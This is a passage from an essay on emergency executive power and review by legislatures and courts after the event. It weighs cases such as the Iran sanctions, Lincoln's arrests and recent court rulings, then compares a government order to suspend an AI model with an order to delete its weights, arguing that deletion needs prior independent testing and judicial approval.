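Officials who act under an old law usually claim that consent to a category of action covers the particular act. This argument worked best for the Iran sanctions, because the Security Council had agreed in 2015 to one specific consequence for one country. In South Korea and Canada, courts held the governments to the conditions attached to the consent and found that they had not met them, although the Canadian government's appeal is pending.

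If a law's limits are very loose, a court may uphold an action that legislators can't plausibly be said to have agreed to. A fairer test is whether someone who voted for the law could have described the later order when they voted. Diplomats on the Security Council in 2015 could have described the return of sanctions almost exactly, but an order to switch off a chatbot worldwide is one that members of Congress could hardly have described in 2018.

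Governments that seek ratification rely on a different claim, that legislatures can freely decide whether to approve an action even after it has become hard to reverse. Of the four measures that won approval while in force, Lincoln's was the most dangerous to reject, and the Canadian declaration was far safer to reject. Both legislatures approved, so approval is poor evidence of how free they were to refuse.

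Legislatures can refuse even when refusal risks serious harm. The House rejected the bank rescue during a financial panic, though members knew they could vote again within days. A partial refusal, such as Congress's decision to leave Lincoln's arrests out of its ratification, is better evidence that a legislature was free to refuse than full approval is.

The claim that review after the event restrains the next official has the least support. Courts ruled against governments early in the pandemic, and the later fall in violations is consistent with the claim, but having more time to plan may also have helped governments avoid violations. Lesotho's High Court held that the prime minister had dissolved parliament illegally, and Malawi's courts stopped a national lockdown that had bypassed legislators. In El Salvador, however, President Nayib Bukele defied three rulings against arbitrary detention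 and later had the judges removed, as Kolvani and colleagues describe.

*The Bound Executive*, a survey of more than 100 countries, found that courts, legislatures and local governments restrained national leaders in 2020. This counts against Posner and Vermeule's view that such bodies cannot do so, but it is mostly evidence of restraint during an emergency. Peltz likewise found less abuse in democracies with an independent high court and an opposition able to investigate. Officials there may behave better because they expect to face such a court themselves, rather than because they learned from a report on their predecessors. Or countries with strong courts may simply elect more cautious leaders.

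### A suspension and a deletion

Suppose a government is worried about a model that runs only on its developer's servers. It could order the developer to suspend the model for two weeks and keep the weights, or to permanently delete every copy of the weights.

A law passed in advance can authorize the suspension fairly well, because legislators can specify the act down to the number of days and so know what they are consenting to. If they also had to vote within seven days, members might worry about an attack in the meantime, but at least half the suspension would remain, and a no vote would put the model back online.

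Deletion does far more harm than a halt if officials are wrong. In the earlier example, a two-week halt did 1 unit of harm, so it was worthwhile if the chance of an attack that would do 100 units was above 1 percent. If the model would otherwise have stayed in use for two years, deletion would take away 104 weeks of use instead of two. That is 52 units of harm by the same measure, so deletion would be worthwhile only if the chance of the same attack was above 52 percent. The developer might reduce the loss by training a replacement, though this could take months and would not reproduce the same model exactly.

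Deletion also adds less protection than it seems to. Once the model is offline and its weights are secured, deleting them only guards against theft or a later decision to turn the model back on. Those dangers can be serious, but they rarely require an immediate response.

A check after the event would be nearly useless if the order were to delete a model. The vote in Seoul worked because martial law was still in force, but no vote or court ruling could restore a deleted model, however soon it came. A court could only award the developer money, which is what the Credit Suisse bondholders hope to recover. Deletion would also destroy the best evidence of whether the order was justified. Anthropic and the government disagreed in June about what a jailbreak could do, and outside experts could have settled much of that by testing the model. With the weights gone, a judge or an inquiry would have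 to rely on whatever records the two sides had kept.

Deletion therefore needs a decision about the particular model as well as a general law that allows such orders. Before a model is deleted, independent experts should test it, the developer should have a hearing, and a court or the legislature should approve the order. A suspension allows time for this, because two weeks would be enough for a judge to hear an urgent case.

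If thieves might be minutes away from copying the weights, the developer could usually disconnect the servers, or encrypt the weights and give the key to a court. Either step would stop the theft as deletion would, but the weights could be returned later. If neither was possible, the law could let a judge approve deletion by telephone that night and guarantee the developer compensation if the danger turned out not to be real.
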